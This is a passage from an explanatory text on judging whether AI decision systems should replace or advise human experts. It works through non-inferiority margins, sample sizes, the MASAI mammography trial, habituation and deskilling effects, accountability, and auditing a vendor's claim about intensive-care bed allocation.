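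## Deciding on use from the results of a comparison

After comparing an AI with its specialists, a hospital can let the AI decide alone, give its advice to the specialists, hand over only some of the cases, or carry on without it. Most comparisons test the AI and the experts only separately, so a win for the AI doesn't show that its advice will improve the specialists' decisions.

### Why an expert with AI can do worse than the AI

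Suppose a specialist and an AI each decide the same 100 cases. Both are right in 75, only the AI is right in 15, only the specialist is right in 5, and both are wrong in 5. The AI scores 90 and the specialist 80. If the specialist sees the AI's advice and always knows when to follow it, she scores 95. More realistically, she might follow it in 10 of the 15 cases where only the AI is right and in 2 of the 5 where only she is right. She then scores 88, which is higher than her score without the advice but lower than the AI's.

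Experiments show the same pattern on average. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) combined 1,955 measurements from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI outperformed people alone by about half a standard deviation. In the 171 measurements that also covered the AI alone, the combination did about a third of a standard deviation worse than the better of the person and the AI. AI agents did most of the reviewing, and the human checks were small, but the same researchers found the same pattern in an earlier review done by hand. Results varied widely between studies. Combinations tended to do better when people and AI handled different parts of the task, although this may reflect other differences between the experiments.

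Medical studies show how much accuracy can be lost when physicians decide with an AI's help instead of the AI deciding alone. In *RareLens* (2026), an AI handled 21.3% of rare-disease cases correctly from start to finish, compared with 10.0% for physicians who had its help and 0.8% for physicians without it. The physicians had to commit to an assessment before they saw the AI's output, which may have made them reluctant to change their minds. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) had 101 American physicians work on cases with and without access to GPT-5.4. Access improved their treatment plans, but they often left out the AI's good suggestions and still scored below many AI systems alone. Plans that included those suggestions would have scored higher than both the physicians and the AI.

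Making advice more persuasive doesn't necessarily solve this. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), AI advice raised the accuracy of 46 physicians from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians who had been wrong accepted a correct answer 77% of the time when a citation supported it, versus 34% without one. But physicians who had been right resisted a wrong answer 35% of the time when it came with a citation, versus 92% without one. If the citations caused these changes, they add 43 correct answers per 100 cases where only the AI is right and lose 57 per 100 where only the physician is right. Citations would then improve accuracy only if the AI is right in more than 57% of the cases where exactly one of the two is right.

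If the AI will handle only some cases, evaluators also have to test the rule that selects those cases. An AI that is excellent at easy cases could still do harm if the rule sends it hard ones.

### Showing that an AI is not too much worse

A faster or cheaper AI may be worth using even if its decisions are no better than the experts'. Evaluators then have to show that the AI's decisions aren't much worse. Before collecting results, they set a *non-inferiority margin*, the largest shortfall against the human baseline they will accept. The AI is *non-inferior* if the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference lies on the acceptable side of the margin.

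Suppose experts make serious errors in 5% of cases and a shortfall of 2 percentage points is tolerable. If the AI is in fact exactly as good as the experts, the number of cases needed in each group is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p)/Δ² = 7.84 × 2 × 0.05 × 0.95/0.02² ≈ 1,860,

or roughly 1,900 with a small reserve. Here p is the error rate and Δ is the margin. The 1.96 limits the chance of passing an AI that is really 2 points worse to 2.5%, and the 0.84 provides an 80% chance (the *power*) of passing one that is as good as the experts.

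The number of cases needed depends heavily on the assumptions. With a margin of 1 point, each group needs about 7,450 cases. Showing that the AI is within the 2-point margin takes about 750 cases per group if its true error rate is 4%, but more than 8,000 if it is 6%.

Evaluators sometimes run a much smaller test, find no significant difference and conclude that the AI is as good as the experts. The table shows why this is a mistake.

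| Cases in each group | Experts' serious errors | AI's serious errors | Difference in points (95% interval) | Within the 2-point margin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 5.0% | 8.0% | 3.0 (−1.8 to 7.8) | Not shown |
| 1,900 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 0.0 (−1.4 to 1.4) | Yes |
| 20,000 | 5.0% | 5.6% | 0.6 (0.2 to 1.0) | Yes, though clearly worse |

There is no statistically significant difference in the first test, but the AI could be making more than twice as many serious errors as the experts. In the third test, the AI is significantly worse, but by less than the maximum difference the evaluators had agreed to accept.

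The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) applies the same reasoning to medicines. Showing *equivalence* requires the interval to stay within a margin on both sides. The agency also warns that a badly run trial can make two treatments look more alike than they are. For example, if the true error rates are 5% and 8% but reviewers overlook half of all errors, they will record about 2.5% and 4%. The recorded gap is then 1.5 points instead of 3, and in a large enough trial the AI would wrongly pass. Meeting the margin doesn't guarantee approval, because the agency still weighs all the benefits and risks.

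### Who should set the margin

In a hospital with 10,000 cases a year, a margin of 2 percentage points allows up to 200 extra serious errors a year. Willems, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *How can non-inferiority studies with mortality end points be ethically justified?*, argue that anyone who calls such a shortfall "acceptable" should say who it is acceptable to. They think it should mainly be acceptable to the patients, who bear the risk and know how much they value the benefits offered in return. *Interpreting the results of noninferiority trials* recommends a panel of patients, clinicians and researchers, and a smaller margin when the outcome is death.

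In practice, researchers often choose the margin less carefully. Willems and colleagues cite a review of 67 trials in which deaths were all or part of the main outcome, with margins ranging from 0.4% to 19%. In the trial plans they read themselves, researchers mostly copied the margin from earlier studies or gave no reason for it. In conference slides, Phillips describes the margin as, in practice, the largest loss that funders, reviewers and regulators will accept.

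Willems and colleagues are involved in a trial that tests whether some heart patients can do without an implanted defibrillator. About 4.75% of patients with the implant die each year. Going without the implant could still count as non-inferior if about 5.26% of patients without it died each year, which is about 5 more deaths per 1,000 patients. In return, patients would avoid infections and other complications of the implant. Some would probably accept that trade, and Willems and colleagues consider it patronising to assume otherwise without asking them.

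The people exposed to a decision system's errors may not be the ones who benefit from it. A patient may accept slightly less accurate triage to be seen today instead of in three months, but has little reason to accept it so that the hospital can save on salaries. The hospital should also measure whether waiting times fall, since shorter waits were the patients' reason for accepting the extra risk.

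### Stages of evidence

It makes sense to collect evidence in stages, so that few people are at risk while evaluators know little about the system.

1. Evaluators test the AI on past cases, including rare emergencies. This can rule out a bad system cheaply, but the records leave out some of what experts knew and often the results of options they rejected.
2. They run the AI silently beside the experts. The system makes a recommendation for each new case, and evaluators record it without showing it to anyone. They learn whether it copes with current data and how often it disagrees with the experts, but not how the experts would respond to its advice.
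3. They run a randomised trial of the arrangement they intend to use, and measure what happens to people.
4. They introduce the system at a few sites or for low-risk cases, with experts ready to take over.
5. They keep monitoring results for as long as the system is in use, and repeat earlier stages after important updates.

A system for sorting routine emails doesn't need all five. One that chooses treatments for dangerous illnesses probably does.

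### What the MASAI trial showed

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial in Sweden went further than most trials by following women for two years to count the cancers that screening had missed. In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software sent low-risk images to one radiologist and high-risk images to two, and highlighted suspicious areas. The trial therefore tested the software's advice together with a change in how many radiologists read some of the images.

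The researchers checked safety before the trial was complete. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that among the first 80,033 women, screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without. The reading workload fell by 44%. A later analysis found 29% more cancers in the AI group, but finding more cancers at screening doesn't by itself show that women are better off.

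The main outcome was therefore *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and either before the next screening is due or within two years. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues report the final results for about 106,000 women in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
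| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer who were cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rate of interval cancers with AI was 0.88 times the rate with standard screening, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had set a non-inferiority margin of 20%, so the upper limit had to be below 1.20, and AI-supported screening narrowly met this requirement. The trial didn't show that AI-supported screening was better on this outcome, because a 12% fall could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41), but ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) presents the fall as an established reduction.

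The rise in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared in the following two years (interval cancers). Some of the other 65 might have come to light later, and some might never have caused harm. Chance may also have played a part. Even if the AI had prevented no interval cancers, the extra detections would have raised sensitivity to 78%. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, points out that most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, and considers this a sign of real benefit. Later screening rounds should provide better evidence, because if the AI finds cancers earlier, radiologists should find fewer in the same women next time.

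The trial supports using AI in place of the second radiologist for low-risk mammograms in programmes like Sweden's, because this saves a great deal of work without an unacceptable rise in missed cancers. It doesn't support screening by AI alone, as Gommers also says, since at least one radiologist read every image. All the radiologists had moderate to high experience. The trial used one AI system and one type of mammography machine, and it didn't measure deaths from breast cancer.

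The software has changed since the trial, which used version 1.7 of a system called Transpara. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, version 2.1 gave the highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, compared with 87.1% for version 1.7. That looks like an improvement, but the score determines which women get a second reader, so hospitals should test a new version without acting on its scores before they rely on it.

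### How people adapt to advice

A trial measures how people use AI advice during the trial, but they may use it differently later. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of such advice dealt with this problem. They distinguish four effects, which an invented example can illustrate. Suppose doctors are right in 80% of cases without AI, 86% on the first day they use it and 83% after six months. If the hospital then takes the AI away, they are right in only 77%.

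- The *immediate effect* is the gain on first use, here 6 points.
- The *habituation effect* is the change that comes with repeated use, here a loss of 3 points.
- The *global effect* is the sum of these two, here a gain of 3 points, and is what the hospital gets in the long run.
- The *skilling effect* is the change in how well doctors work without the AI after a period of using it, here a loss of 3 points.

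A one-week trial at this hospital would have shown twice the benefit it eventually got. The gain could shrink because doctors stop checking the advice or because they start ignoring it, and the hospital would have to interview or observe them to find out which. Getting used to the advice can also help, as when clinical officers in Kenya became better at acting on warnings after coaching.

Showing advice in a random half of cases may also give a wrong estimate of the effect of showing it in every case. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, argue that how often people see advice can change how readily they follow it. A judge who sees a risk score in only half of her cases, as in Dane County, may largely ignore it to keep her decisions consistent, and might follow it more if she saw it every time. The trial would then underestimate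 the effect of full use. But if the score labels so many people high-risk that she can't act on all the warnings, full use might make her follow it less, and the trial would overestimate the effect. When Raji and Liu simulated such reactions with the Dane County data, the estimated effect on decisions changed by up to ten times for one group of defendants. They assumed the reactions instead of observing them, so this shows only how large the error could be.

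A simplified calculation based on Wang and Baiocchi's model shows the size of the problem. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time on yes-or-no decisions, and long exposure to its advice in every case raises doctors' agreement with it by 20 percentage points. In a trial that gives advice in only half of the cases, agreement rises by 10 points. Each extra point of agreement raises accuracy by 0.8 points through cases where the AI is right and lowers it by 0.2 points through cases where it is wrong, a net gain of 0.6 points. The trial misses 10 points of agreement, so it understates the long-run benefit by 6 points. If the AI were right less than half the time, the trial would understate the harm.

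Wang and Baiocchi propose a design in which some experts always get the advice, some never do, some start getting it at different times and some stop getting it at different times. This design can estimate all four effects, but it requires many experts. In one set of simulations, it needed at least 175 experts to estimate the global effect more accurately than case-by-case randomisation when exposure had a strong effect, and about 3,700 when the effect was weak.

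Evidence that doctors lose skill when they use AI is still limited. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a Polish study of colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. In examinations done without AI, doctors found a precancerous growth 28.4% of the time before their clinics introduced AI and 22.4% of the time afterwards. The study was observational, so differences between patients or heavier workloads may explain some of the fall. If the loss of skill is real, a hospital whose software fails can't count on its doctors to perform as well as they did before AI was introduced.

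### What performance cannot settle

High accuracy doesn't settle who is responsible for a system's errors. Wu and colleagues note that developers expect physicians to review every output and take responsibility for it, although the models can't reliably indicate when an output is uncertain. Such review may be impossible in practice. A doctor who has one hour to approve 200 recommendations gets 18 seconds for each, which is enough time to sign them but not to check them. It would be unfair to blame her for errors she had no time to find. A hospital that wants a doctor to be responsible has to give her the time, the information and the authority to overrule the AI. Otherwise the hospital or the developer should accept responsibility before the system affects any patients.

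People also need a way to contest a decision. Suppose an AI refuses a man a loan because his file contains someone else's unpaid debt. However accurate the system is on average, he can correct the error only if he learns which facts counted against him and can reach someone with the power to change the result. Appeals also help the bank by revealing mistakes that its records don't show. Human decisions are often hard to contest too, so evaluators should compare the new appeals process with the current one.

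How much evidence an organization needs before using an AI decision-maker depends partly on whether the decisions can be reversed. A bank can approve a loan next week that it wrongly refused today, so it can reasonably start with weaker evidence and correct mistakes as it finds them. A hospital assigning beds needs stronger evidence, because a patient who is wrongly made to wait may die.

### The cost of waiting

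If an AI is better than current care, each year of further testing leads to deaths that using it would have prevented. Wu and colleagues' test of medical advice included an option of doing nothing, which risked severe harm in 37% of cases, compared with between 2.9% and 24.6% for the individual AI models. This argument against delay is strong where patients would otherwise get no advice, but weaker where they would see a doctor, because the AI then has to be better than the doctor.

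How long to wait depends on how likely the system is to be harmful. Suppose a group of hospitals treats 20,000 patients a year for an illness that kills 10% of them. If an AI works as hoped, it prevents one death per 100 patients, so a two-year delay results in 400 deaths that it would have prevented. If it has a hidden fault, it causes three extra deaths per 100 patients, or 1,200 if it is used for everyone during those two years. On these figures, immediate use saves lives on average only if the chance of a fault is below 25%.

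The hospitals can randomly assign half of their patients to the AI instead of using it for everyone or no one. This halves both the harm from delay and the harm from any fault in the AI. With 20,000 patients in each group, they would have a better than 90% chance of detecting the benefit if it exists, and they could stop early if deaths rose. Hospitals that can't install a system everywhere at once can choose at random which sites get it first, which adds little or no delay.

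### Auditing a claim about intensive-care beds

Suppose a company tells a hospital that an AI should allocate intensive-care beds because it won 70% of blind comparisons with specialists. The hospital would need to know at least the following.

| What the hospital must know | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| How many cases there were, and how the company counted ties | With 50 independent cases and no ties, the true win rate could be anywhere from about 57% to 83%. |
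| Who the specialists were, and what they could see | Specialists with only a written summary may do better at the bedside. |
| What the company asked the judges, how often they agreed, and whether they recognised the AI | The 70% may reflect the judges' views on age or order of arrival, or a liking for longer answers. |
| How bad the AI's worst decisions were | Even 100 cases without a fatal mistake are compatible with a rate of 3%. |
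| Whether the judges saw one patient at a time | A bed for one patient may mean no bed for another. |
| What happened to patients, including those without a bed | Judges can prefer decisions that lead to more deaths. |
| Whether the AI would decide alone or advise a doctor | The comparison tested neither a doctor with the AI's advice nor how doctors adapt to it. |
| Who answers for mistakes, and how a family can object within minutes | No win rate answers this, and a later appeal may come too late. |

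Assessing patients one at a time could be enough to undermine the claim. Suppose there are 20 patients and the unit has 10 free beds. The specialists admit 10, while the AI, which considers each patient separately, recommends admitting 14. Judges who also see one patient at a time may well prefer the AI's more generous decisions, even though the hospital doesn't have enough beds to carry them out. A fair test would give both sides the same 20 patients and 10 beds, and ask judges to compare the complete lists of admissions.

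Scarce beds also complicate a trial. Wang and Baiocchi point out that when decision-makers compete for the same intensive-care beds, advice to one can affect the patients of another. If the AI's advice gets some patients admitted first, the comparison group may do worse because fewer beds are left. The hospital would have to join with others, randomise whole units, and count deaths among all patients who needed a bed.

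The claim supports only the narrow conclusion that, on the test cases, these judges preferred the AI's answers to those of these specialists more often than not. That is enough reason to run the AI silently for a few months and have doctors review the cases in which it disagrees with the staff, but the hospital shouldn't let it allocate any beds yet. Meanwhile, the hospital can decide with patients and the public who should get a bed first.
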